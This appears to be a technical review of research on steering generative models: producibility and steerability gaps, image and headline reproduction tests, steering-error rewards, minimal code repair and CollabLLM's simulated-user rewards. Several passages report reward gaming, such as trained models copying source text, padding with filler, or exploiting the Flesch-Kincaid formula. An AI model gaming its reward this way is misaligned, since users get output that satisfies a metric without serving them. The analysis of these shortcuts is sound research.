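For comparison, the researchers trained other models with an ordinary answer-quality reward, using the same critic but allowing only one attempt per prompt and giving no comments. At test time, every model received the critic's comments and had up to 10 attempts (Llama 2) or 20 (Llama 3). The table shows how often, as a percentage, the models met all the constraints after training on five tasks together.

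| Training | Llama 2, training tasks | Llama 2, new tasks | Llama 3, training tasks | Llama 3, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 55.4 | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| Single answers | 70.7 | 52.4 | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| Attempts with feedback | 74.6 | 58.5 | 90.8 | 85.2 |

The new tasks included building a word from given letters and sorting students into groups by their preferences. Rewarding single answers did not help on these tasks and made Llama 2 somewhat worse. Training with feedback improved both Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Llama 3 improved by only one point, so the evidence that using corrections is a general skill comes mostly from Llama 2, the older and weaker model.

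On the first attempt, the models trained on single answers did at least as well as the CORGI models, but the CORGI models overtook them as feedback accumulated. Assistants A and B in the earlier example show the same pattern.

The reward still leaves out things that a user would care about. A perfect fourth attempt gets the same reward as a perfect first one, so the model isn't trained to save the user's time. The reward also doesn't penalize spoiling a good draft in a later attempt, because only the best score counts. Apart from any mistakes by the classifiers, every objection in training is valid, so the model can learn to accept corrections but gets no practice in rejecting mistaken ones.

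For constraints that a program can check, a developer could add that practice fairly easily by having the critic sometimes object to a draft that already meets every constraint, and rewarding the model for leaving the draft alone. The problem is harder when a tenant says that a letter still isn't firm enough, because no program can determine whether the objection is valid or how much firmer the next draft should be.

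## A test that separates steerability from output quality

If the tenant still dislikes the letter after five drafts, the model may be unable to write the letter they want, or it may be able to write it but only in response to a prompt the tenant hasn't thought of. A score for the fifth draft would be the same in both cases. Vafa and colleagues count only the second problem as poor steerability and devised a test that measures it separately.

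### The producibility and steerability gaps

Suppose the tenant could score every possible letter from 0 to 10. The best imaginable letter scores 10, the best one the model can write under any prompt scores 9, and the one the tenant ends up with scores 5. Of the 5 points lost, 1 is the producibility gap, which is what a user loses because the model can't produce the ideal output. The other 4 are the steerability gap, which is what a user loses by not getting the best output the model can produce.

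Let $r(x)$ be the user's score for output $x$, $X$ the set of all imaginable outputs, $S$ the set the model can produce, and $h$ the output the user actually gets. Then

$$\underbrace{\max_{x \in X} r(x) - r(h)}_{\text{total shortfall}} = \underbrace{\max_{x \in X} r(x) - \max_{x \in S} r(x)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\max_{x \in S} r(x) - r(h)}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

The equation is true by definition, since the middle terms cancel. It is useful because two models can leave a user equally dissatisfied for different reasons:

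| Model | Best imaginable | Best it can make | What the user gets | Producibility gap | Steerability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Responsive | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Training the capable model to write better letters would close a gap of only one point, but the responsive model needs that kind of training.

Both gaps are hard to measure because nobody can read everything a model could write, and only the user knows how they would score each output. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing the goal themselves. They sample an output from a model, show it to a person, and ask the person to steer the same model to reproduce it. They then measure how similar the result is to the original output. Because the model has already produced the goal, the producibility gap is zero, and any remaining difference is due to steering.

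Other targets would mix the two gaps. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, had 1,893 people try to recreate images, mostly from stock-photo sites, that the models may not have been able to draw at all. People using OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3 got closer than people using its predecessor, DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced about half of the improvement. The other half came from users writing different prompts for the newer model, on average 24% longer. Those prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so users had evidently adapted to what the newer model could do.

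### Steering an image model back to its own image

Vafa and colleagues tested ten image models with 554 goal images. Participants saw a goal and had five attempts to write a prompt that would reproduce it. Other people then compared the results with the goals and rated 60% of the attempts as unsatisfactory.

Practice helped only a little. In 62% of cases, raters found the fifth image closer to the goal than the first, where 50% would mean no progress. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

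The participants' descriptions were only part of the problem. Raters judged whether each participant's first prompt better described the goal or the image that the model made from it, and they chose the goal 54% of the time. If the model followed prompts closely, raters should usually choose its image, because the model made it from the prompt. However, a vague prompt such as "a dog on a beach" could fit both images equally well, which would give a figure near 50%. The result therefore doesn't show that the model failed to follow the prompt in 54% of cases.

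The researchers also tested how much of the users' progress came from luck. The best of a user's five images was on average 23% more similar to the goal than the first, according to DreamSim, a program that estimates how alike two images look to people. But the best of several attempts will often beat the first even if the user learns nothing. To measure this effect, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite users' first prompts without seeing the goal or any of the generated images. With as many rewrites as the users had, the best resulting images achieved 52% of the users' improvement, and with 20 rewrites, 87%.

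This doesn't mean that a rewriter blind to the user's goal could replace the user, because the researchers used that goal to find the best rewrite. When Jahani and colleagues had GPT-4 silently rewrite every prompt before it reached DALL-E 3, the newer model's advantage shrank by 58%. The rewrites often added unnecessary details or changed the meaning. Variations can help when the user gets to choose among them, which a single hidden rewrite doesn't allow.

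### Steering a language model back to a headline

For the language version of the test, Vafa and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrite news headlines in particular styles. Participants saw the original headline and the rewritten one, which was their goal. They had five attempts to write instructions that would turn the original into the goal, and they could not use words that appeared only in the goal.

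Across 118 goal headlines, raters were very satisfied with the results only 17% of the time. They judged the last attempt closer to the goal than the first in 47% of cases (standard error 3 points), so there was no sign that the attempts improved.

One participant had to turn a headline about what James Gandolfini's son had learned into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". They first asked for something like a skeptical scientific article, and the model's headline was already close, with the words "Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination". The participant kept that whole instruction and added requests for a more creative opening, a less scientific tone and less fancy wording. The fifth headline was "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", which seems further from the goal. By then the prompt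 asked for both a scientific tone and a less scientific one, so the model was only partly at fault.

This test differs from the correction tests in the previous section. In the example, the participant never told the model which parts of a headline to keep. A model that responds well to corrections would help only if users could say what was wrong, and here they often seem to have struggled with that.

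### Letting users choose instead of describe

People may recognize a better image more easily than they can describe it. Vafa and colleagues therefore built an alternative to repeated prompting, called image steering:

1. The user writes one prompt, and the model draws an image.
2. The system shows two variations of the image.
3. The user picks one of them or keeps the current image.
4. The system makes new variations of the chosen image, for four rounds in total.

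The model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns random noise into an image. If $z$ is the noise behind the current image and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, a variation starts from

$$z' = \frac{(1-s)\,z + s\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{s^2 + (1-s)^2}}$$

The share $s$ controls how much the variation differs from the old image, and the denominator keeps the overall amount of noise constant. At $s = 0.1$, the old noise has a weight of 0.99 and the fresh noise 0.11, so the variation stays close to the old image. At $s = 1$, the old noise has no influence.

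The user has little to choose between if the variations are too similar, and may lose what they liked about the current image if the variations are too different. Reinforcement learning set the size of the variations in each round by choosing one of ten values of $s$.

Training with real people would have been expensive, so a program simulated the user. It always picked the image most similar to the goal according to DreamSim. The reward was the increase in similarity from the first image to the last. Over 60,000 simulated sessions, the training procedure kept a running average of the reward for each value of $s$ in each round, and increasingly chose the values with higher averages. The system that made the suggestions had no access to the goal. Bentley (2025) calls this method Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering in a master's thesis on the same work, *The Steerability of Generative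 Models*.

Unlike an answer-quality reward, this reward gives a suggestion credit only for helping the user end up closer to the goal, not for being attractive in itself. The simulated picker is much simpler than the simulated users who converse with language models, because it never has to write a message.

Vafa and colleagues then compared the methods in a test with 500 real people. One set of goal images showed varied scenes, and the other showed abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The table shows how often the final image was closer to the goal than the first image was, with the average gain in similarity in parentheses.

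| Steering method | Varied scenes | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | 54.7% (0.025) | 56.2% (0.029) |
| Choosing images, untrained suggestions | 62.0% (0.040) | 66.8% (0.053) |
| Choosing images, trained suggestions | 74.2% (0.053) | 70.7% (0.072) |

The trained system more than doubled the average gain from text prompts, but slightly more than half of the extra gain came from letting users choose images, before any training. The evidence that reinforcement learning helped is weaker. It raised the success rate on the varied scenes by 12 points, but each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so some of the difference could be chance.

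The comparison also favors image steering because its users could keep a good image and build on it, while people using text prompts got a new one each time. In a separate survey, letting people fix the random seed (the number that determines the starting noise) did not significantly improve text steering. This suggests that keeping the same noise isn't enough. Even with the same noise, a new prompt can change an image that the user wanted to keep.

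A language model that writes word by word has no starting noise to adjust, so a text version of image steering would need another way to generate alternatives. *DimSteer* (2026) uses sliders for aspects of style that the system discovers automatically. *DimSteer* and *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) both compare special controls with ordinary prompting, in studies with only 16 and 12 participants. *DimSteer* used the same language model for both interfaces, so any difference between them would come from the way users steer. The tenant's equivalent of image steering would be choosing between two revised letters, though reading letters takes longer than glancing at images.

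### Reachable by which messages?

Calling an output "reachable" could mean that a user does get it, or only that some sequence of messages would produce it. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to direct systems such as aircraft, uses the second meaning. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, apply it to generative models. They treat the user as a controller who can send messages and observe outputs but can't see or change the model's internal state. From an opening context $c_0$, the outcomes reachable after $n$ turns are

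$$\mathcal{R}(c_0, \mathcal{I}, n) = \{\zeta : \text{some messages } \iota_0, \ldots, \iota_{n-1} \in \mathcal{I} \text{ lead to } \zeta\}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a measured property of the output, such as its formality, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of messages the user may send. The definition requires only that suitable messages exist, not that a person would think of them.

This lets us divide the steerability gap further. The capable model's best letter scored 9, and the tenant got one that scored 5. Suppose the best letter obtainable with five ordinary messages scores 7. Then 2 of the 4 points are lost because no five ordinary messages would produce a better letter, and the other 2 because the tenant didn't find the right messages. A developer might recover the first 2 points by changing how the model responds to ordinary requests, and the other 2 by having the model help the tenant with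 questions or suggestions.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate reachable sets by sampling conversations. They divide the range of outcomes into $N$ bins and run at least

$$m = \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

conversations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this finds every bin in which a share $p$ or more of such conversations would end. For 10 bins, with $\delta$ and $p$ both at 5%, 104 conversations are enough. The method makes no assumptions about how the model works, but the result applies only to the kind of messages tested.

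In the main experiment, small language models tried to write stories at a requested formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, an automated user said whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured values. When the first request contained no examples, none of the three models could cover the whole range within five turns from at least 90% of the openings. With five examples in the first request, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B could. Even then, the models often overshot, although the feedback showed exactly how far off they were.

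A model can also cover a wide range of values without reliably producing the one requested. Larger Qwen models covered more of the formality range, but with one turn and no examples, the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for values chosen at random. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure calibration, or how closely the output matches the request, separately from reachability.

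Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the values that Gemma3-4B didn't reach as provably unreachable, but the guarantee covers only the standard messages in the experiment, not everything a user might type. Cheng and colleagues had checked that some prompt could reach the requested values. The means of control also affect what image models can be made to produce. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) found that prompts quickly became less able to produce a concept as the quality of the training data fell, while steering often still produced it reliably.

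### Old models and artificial goals

The models that Vafa and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the image models among them drew a new picture for every prompt. Current systems can edit an existing picture, and they have improved rapidly. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny, 2026) tested models on 100 series of ten edits each, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-Image-1 completed all ten edits in 1% of the series, Nano Banana Pro in 91% and GPT-Image-2 in 96%.

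The poor results from the older image models are therefore not a good guide to current ones. But the newer test was designed to use clear, feasible edits, so it shows that models can carry out instructions but doesn't show whether users can put what they want into words. Image quality may also still decline over a long series of edits. *Banana100* (2026) reports that Nano Banana Pro's images begin to deteriorate after about five to ten edits.

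Another limitation is that participants were assigned a goal. They knew exactly what they were aiming for, which should make steering easier than it is for real users, who often don't. But they also had to match one particular output, when a real user might be happy with many. It's therefore unclear whether the test overstates or understates how hard steering is in practice.

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) let people try to generate images they had imagined themselves. A structured process for drawing out their preferences improved their average rating for the "intentionality gap", one of four measures of how well the images matched what they had imagined, from 3.88 to 4.91. This is closer to ordinary use, but such a study can't separate the two gaps because nobody can tell whether the model could make the image a person imagined.

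The ban on using the goal's words makes the headline test especially artificial, because a real user who wanted the word "progeny" could just ask for it. But without the ban, participants could have dictated the whole headline, and the test would have measured only whether the model could copy. The 17% figure is therefore better evidence about steering by description than about steering in general.

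Sampling goals from the model also favors outputs it produces often. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) points out that requests to make a text more formal and longer are common, while requests to make it more formal but shorter are rare. A test based on steering error, the distance between the requested change and the actual one, can give both kinds of request equal weight.

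### A model with only one output

A model that always drew the same cat would get a perfect score on the reproduction test, because the goal would be that cat and any prompt would produce it. For a user who wanted a bridge, the producibility gap would be very large, but the steerability gap would be zero, because the user would still get the best output the model could make.

Vafa and colleagues showed a milder version of this by limiting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to one, two or three random seeds. With fewer seeds, users could more easily reproduce the model's own images, but the model became worse at matching images from other models. The same could happen with language models that have lost variety during instruction tuning. If a model gives only about six different answers to a request, steering it back to one of them should be easier than if it gives forty.

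If a developer uses the test as a training reward, the model could score higher by producing fewer different outputs, without getting better at following its user. Image steering avoids this problem because it trains only the suggestions and leaves the image model unchanged. A developer who trained the model itself would also need to measure the producibility gap, using goals from another source.

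## Using the distance from the requested change as a reward

Goals can also come from measurements of text. The tenant wants a letter that is firmer but doesn't sound as if a lawyer wrote it, which means more of one property and no more of another. If a program could measure both, a developer could write the request as two target numbers and score a model by how far its draft is from them. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* applies this idea to rewriting tasks, first to test existing models and then as a training reward.

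### Requests as points

The researchers measured four properties of a text:

- reading difficulty, using the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates a US school grade from the number of words per sentence and syllables per word,
- formality, using a score that rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections,
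- lexical diversity, or how far a text typically runs before it starts to repeat its words,
- length in words.

They rescaled each property so that 0 and 1 mark the ends of its usual range in 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and summaries of TV episodes. For reading difficulty, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9.

Suppose a teacher has a story with a reading difficulty of 0.3 (about grade 6) and a formality of 0.4. The teacher wants a version for older pupils, with a difficulty of 0.6 (about grade 9) and the same formality. The model's rewrite has a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.6, so it is slightly too easy and noticeably more formal than the original.

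Call the starting point $z_0$, the target $z^*$ and the output $\hat z$. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the output and the target. It has a part $e_\parallel$ along the direction of the requested change and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it, which give two further measures:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert e_\parallel \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e_\perp \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

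The teacher's rewrite falls 0.1 short in difficulty and is 0.2 too formal, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.224$. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.3 \approx 0.33$, because the model left a third of the requested change undone. The model moved the text by 0.2 in each property, a total distance of 0.283, so orthogonality is $0.2/0.283 \approx 0.71$. Zero is the best score on all three measures.

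Other rewrites of the same story would score as follows:

| Rewrite | Difficulty, formality | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too easy, too formal | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.224 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Right difficulty, much too formal | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Exact copy of the original | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.300 | 1 | 0 |
| Easier instead of harder | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.500 | 1.67 | 0 |

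A pass-or-fail constraint check would reject all four, while these measures show how far and in what way each one missed. But the steering error gives every property equal weight, so it rates the copy and the overly formal rewrite as equally bad, although the teacher could probably use the rewrite and has no use for the copy.

### Side effects in existing models

The main test used 64 texts with 32 requests each. Every request specified changes to three of the four properties, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and included an instruction to leave everything else alone. The researchers scored changes in the same broad bands, so a model didn't lose points for not guessing an exact number.

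The best Llama model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking a random level for each property. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Orthogonality hardly improved with size, and even Llama-3.3-70B had a median of 0.718. The researchers found the same pattern in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families and concluded that side effects are the main obstacle to steering.

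The orthogonality figures somewhat overstate side effects because they also count changing the requested properties in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for a text to be 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal, and the model only makes it 0.3 harder, orthogonality is 0.71 even though the model changed nothing else. Every request in the main test covered three properties, so an unknown part of the 0.718 comes from uneven changes to those properties rather than changes to properties the user didn't mention.

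Requests that specified reading difficulty but not formality provide better evidence of side effects. When asked for a harder text, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal as well. The two often go together in ordinary writing, but a long, rambling sentence full of pronouns and short words scores high on difficulty and low on formality.

The models did worse on requests that go against this association. Llama-3.3-70B had a steering error of 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. The largest models tested from the other three families also did worse on opposed requests. In a preliminary analysis of Llama-3.1-8B's rewrites, the side effects often ran against the correlations in the source texts, so those texts alone don't explain them. If firmness and legal language are linked in a similar way, the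 tenant's request is one of the harder ones.

Asking Llama-3.1-8B to plan its edits first and giving it specific advice, such as to combine short sentences, helped little. The best of these prompts lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high under all of them. Models came closer to the requested amount of change when the prompt left out the instruction to change nothing else.

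Best-of-N sampling, in which the model produces N rewrites and a program keeps the one nearest the target, worked better. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for GPT-4.1 with one attempt. The small model could evidently write better answers than it usually gave, so part of its error was a steerability gap rather than a lack of ability. But each doubling of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so improving a rewrite this way takes many attempts.

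### Training on the steering error

Reinforcement learning can make such rare good attempts more common. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with the steering error as a negative reward, using only two properties, reading difficulty and formality. The training set had 384 texts with eight requests each. Each request asked to change one property, so the other should have stayed the same.

For each request, the model wrote 64 rewrites, and the training procedure kept the eight with the highest rewards and the eight with the lowest. The update compared these 16 rewrites with one another, much as GRPO does. An extra term in the objective made the gap in probability between good and bad rewrites reflect the gap in their rewards, so a rewrite that narrowly missed the requested change had a different effect from one that missed it by a lot.

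The table gives average scores on 1,024 requests about 64 new texts. These requests are easier than those in the main test, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
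| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training cut the steering error by 60%, and the trained model's single attempts beat the best of 128 from the original. Nearly all of the gain came from making changes of the right size. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's running text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but in its results table that figure belongs to best-of-128 sampling.)

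The original model's orthogonality was low partly because the model often changed very little. It returned the source text word for word in 135 of the 1,024 cases. A copy changes nothing, so it has no side effects, and its miscalibration is exactly 1, close to the model's average of 0.986. If each copy counts as zero, the original model's orthogonality on the remaining requests averaged about 0.169, slightly worse than that of the trained model, which never copied. However, orthogonality measures side effects relative to the total change, so a model that makes bigger changes can have larger side effects with the same score.

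### Why each half of the reward fails alone

The model trained only on miscalibration had more than twice the original model's orthogonality, and the one trained only on orthogonality made changes of the wrong size even more often than before. The researchers suggest that each reward left too much unspecified. If the teacher asks for a harder story and the reward measures only difficulty, formality doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in training keeps it steady. Long, formal words are also an easy way to make the story harder.

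An orthogonality reward has the opposite problem, because it ignores how far a rewrite moves in the requested direction. In the teacher's example, a perfect rewrite, an exact copy and a rewrite that makes the text easier instead of harder all get the best possible score. An average miscalibration of 1.463 is worse than the 1 that copying every text would give. A rewrite's miscalibration is above 1 only if it goes the wrong way or overshoots so far that it ends up further from the target than the original text was.

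The steering error avoids both problems because it is zero only when both of its parts are zero. By Pythagoras's theorem, its square is the sum of the squares of the two parts, which for the teacher's rewrite is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$.

### Requests for two changes at once

The researchers also tested whether training on single changes carried over to requests for two. Before training, orthogonality was higher when the two changes went in opposite directions than when they went in the same direction. Afterward, the difference almost disappeared:

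| Requested changes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |
| Difference | 0.114 | 0.005 |

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* presents this as evidence that the model learned to control the two properties more independently. The results only show that the gap closed because scores for the other requests got worse, while scores for opposed requests barely changed. Orthogonality also can't measure side effects here, because there are only two properties and both were requested. It only measures whether the two changes were in the right proportion.

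One example does show the intended skill. A Reddit user's story needed to be more formal but easier to read. The original model turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence beginning "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X", and its longer words raised the reading level by about seven grades. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, so the reading level fell slightly. The researchers chose this example because it had the largest improvement, so it shows what training can achieve rather than what it usually does.

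### When the formula and the reader disagree

Another published example shows that the steering error can fall even when the rewrite is poor. The models were asked to make a news story about a talent show judge much more informal. The original model copied the story. The trained model wrote that the judge was "totally getting roasted on Twitter right now" and continued in long strings of filler words. Formality fell from 0.57 to 0, and the steering error fell from 0.564 to 0.267.

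The remaining 0.267 is entirely a side effect on measured reading difficulty, which rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6 because the filler made the sentences longer. Few readers would find the chatty version almost three grades harder, so the training reward penalized a side effect that may not exist. It also could not detect that the text had become a caricature, which a reader who wanted a relaxed news story might not want.

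Evidence from outside the experiment also counts against the Flesch-Kincaid formula. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared it with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers and found a correlation of 0.16. Language models asked to judge reading ease did better, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56. The formula rates a text as harder to read when its technical terms have more syllables, whether or not the text explains them.

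The formula is also easy to cheat. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, inserted a period at a random point in every sentence written by a simplification program. The grade dropped from 5.0 to 1.4, although the text was full of broken sentences. A model that learned this trick during training would earn a high reward whenever a user wanted an easier text.

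Researchers who train models to simplify text have had to guard against such shortcuts. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024) warns that reinforcement learning can damage a text's meaning if there is no limit on shortening sentences. *Right at My Level* (2026) uses a second model to judge whether the text sounds natural. It also penalizes repetitive template phrases and, to discourage copying, slightly penalizes overlap with a reference text.

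The steering error does not measure meaning. In the evaluation, a language model checked whether the original and the rewrite could be about the same events, and a person reviewed the doubtful cases. This check removes rewrites unrelated to the source, but not those that lose a single fact. The researchers chose simple formulas so that errors in a more complex judge wouldn't be mistaken for errors by the model. They describe the choice as illustrative, and a developer could use better measures without changing the definitions of error.

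### Measuring side effects in code

Side effects are easier to define when a program can check whether an edit worked. For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions and asked models to repair them. Undoing the bugs is a known fix, usually of one or two tokens, so any rewriting beyond that counts as excess. One function needed a change to a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

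The test included newer models than the rewriting study, but being larger or more accurate still didn't guarantee that a model would avoid unnecessary edits. One version of GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the functions, but its excess edits were more than four times those of Claude Opus 4.7. A simple instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. The instruction may have worked better here than in the rewriting test because a model can leave a line of code alone, whereas replacing short words with long ones can change both a text's difficulty and its formality.

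Zhu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that combines success and restraint. If $e$ is the excess, as a share of the function's length, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 - e & \text{if the repair passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Returning the broken function unchanged gets a reward of −0.2, so the model no longer benefits from copying. A working repair with an excess of more than 0.3 gets even less, which is harsh, since most users would prefer a bulky repair to a broken program. Even so, the model didn't become less reliable. On kinds of bugs not seen in training, it repaired 78.2% of the functions with an average excess of 0.050, while a model rewarded only for passing the tests repaired 73.5% with an excess of 0.189. A model trained to imitate minimal repairs fixed 93.2% of functions with familiar kinds of bugs but only 45.8% of those with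 new kinds.

The excess measure also has better support than the reading formula. Three experienced developers compared pairs of working repairs, and in about 95% of the cases they could decide, most of them found the repair with less excess easier to review. However, the method needs a known minimal fix for each training example. Zhu and colleagues had these fixes because they created the bugs, but nobody has a minimal correct revision of the tenant's letter.

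A model can also let the user decide which side effects to accept. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to make arguments more appropriate through separate sentence-level edits, each of which the user can accept or reject. The reward depends on whether each edit preserves meaning, reads fluently and resembles human editing, and on whether the whole argument becomes more appropriate. After several rounds of editing, the results were nearly as appropriate as full rewrites. With separate edits, a tenant could keep a firmer closing paragraph and reject a legal phrase in the opening one.

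### Control at three levels of detail

Steering error depends on how much of a property the user wants. SteerEval, a benchmark that Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, introduced, instead varies how specific the request is. It has three levels, illustrated here with enthusiasm:

1. What to express: be highly enthusiastic.
2. How to express it: use celebratory emphasis.
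3. Which words to use: include "hooray".

The benchmark applies these levels to sentiment, personality and features of language such as redundancy. GPT-4.1 mini gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 4, for expressing the concept, following the original instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low, so a model can't score well by expressing the concept strongly in an answer that isn't fluent or doesn't follow the instruction.

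Xu and colleagues report that control often gets worse as requests become more specific, but this applies to editing a model's activations, not to instructions in words. For Gemma-2-9B, plain instructions averaged about 3.0, 3.2 and 3.1 at the three levels of specificity. One simple editing method fell from 3.0 at the first level to 0.1 at the third, and a trained method fell from 3.0 to 1.9. Stronger edits brought out the concept more, but past a certain point the answers became less fluent and followed the instruction less well.

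SteerEval's results are fairly encouraging for steering with prompts, though they don't contradict the findings on steering error. SteerEval requests one concept at a time and doesn't test whether a model can express it only slightly. Its ratings for fluency and instruction-following would be low for a badly damaged answer, but not for an enthusiastic reply that had also become more formal.

Both tests stop after one reply, and the training run on steering error used one small model and two properties. With more properties, a change in one can disturb the others in more ways, and it isn't known whether the method would still work. The reward also requires a target before the model starts writing. The tenant only decided to ask for a rent reduction after reading the second draft, so nobody could have scored the first draft by its distance from that goal.

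## Rewarding whole conversations with simulated users

If a developer scores a conversation only after it ends, the tenant doesn't need to state a target before the first draft. But training this way takes many conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) needed about 100,000 to train one assistant in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people $10 per conversation in a user study for *CollabLLM*, and at that price 100,000 conversations would cost about a million dollars. Researchers therefore usually use a user simulator, a language model that reads the conversation so far and writes the user's next message.

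### How CollabLLM rewards a reply

CollabLLM is a training method from researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech. It rewards a reply according to how the conversation goes afterwards:

1. The assistant writes a candidate reply to the user's latest message.
2. The simulator and the assistant continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times, starting from the same reply.
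3. A formula scores each of the three conversations.
4. The average of the three scores becomes the reward for the candidate reply.

For a reply $m$ with $n$ simulated continuations, the reward is approximately

$$\text{reward}(m) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\underbrace{S(x_i, g)}_{\text{task success}} - \underbrace{\min(\lambda N_i,\ 1)}_{\text{token penalty}} + \underbrace{J_i}_{\text{interactivity}}\Big]$$

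Here $x_i$ is the result, such as a draft or an answer, at the end of continuation $i$, and $S$ measures how well it matches a reference result $g$. $N_i$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. $J_i$ is another language model's rating of interactivity, from 0 to 1.

For documents, Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 0.0001, so the penalty for 2,000 tokens is 0.2 points. For code and math, $\lambda$ is five times as high, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens and doesn't increase after that.

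Suppose the assistant responds to the tenant's first message by asking whether the letter should demand a repair or a lower rent. The three continuations might score as follows:

| Continuation | Match with the goal letter | Tokens | Token penalty | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.35 |

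The question receives the average reward, 1.15. If writing a draft immediately received 0.85, training would make the question more likely and the immediate draft less likely.

CollabLLM simulates the user with GPT-4o-mini, which has access to the reference result from the start. The assistant never sees that result. The simulator is prompted to make vague or incomplete requests early on, mention personal preferences and make occasional mistakes. Its goal never changes, so it doesn't behave like a user who decides after the second draft to ask for something else.

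### Why good replies may not make a good conversation

A developer could instead score each reply separately and add up the scores, but the total might be high even if the conversation served the user badly. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an engaging article. An assistant could write a good introduction when asked for one, and later a good conclusion, but the two might not fit together. If the assistant asked whether to keep the same tone, that reply would score poorly as a piece of writing but improve the article.

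Summing the scores for each reply also rewards longer conversations. An assistant that needs five attempts, each scoring 7 points, gets 35, while one that satisfies the user with two replies scoring 9 points each gets 18. Averaging the scores would fix this problem, but not the one with the article.

One of the coding conversations shows how different rewards treat the same choice. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides the code immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks about the user's preferences first.

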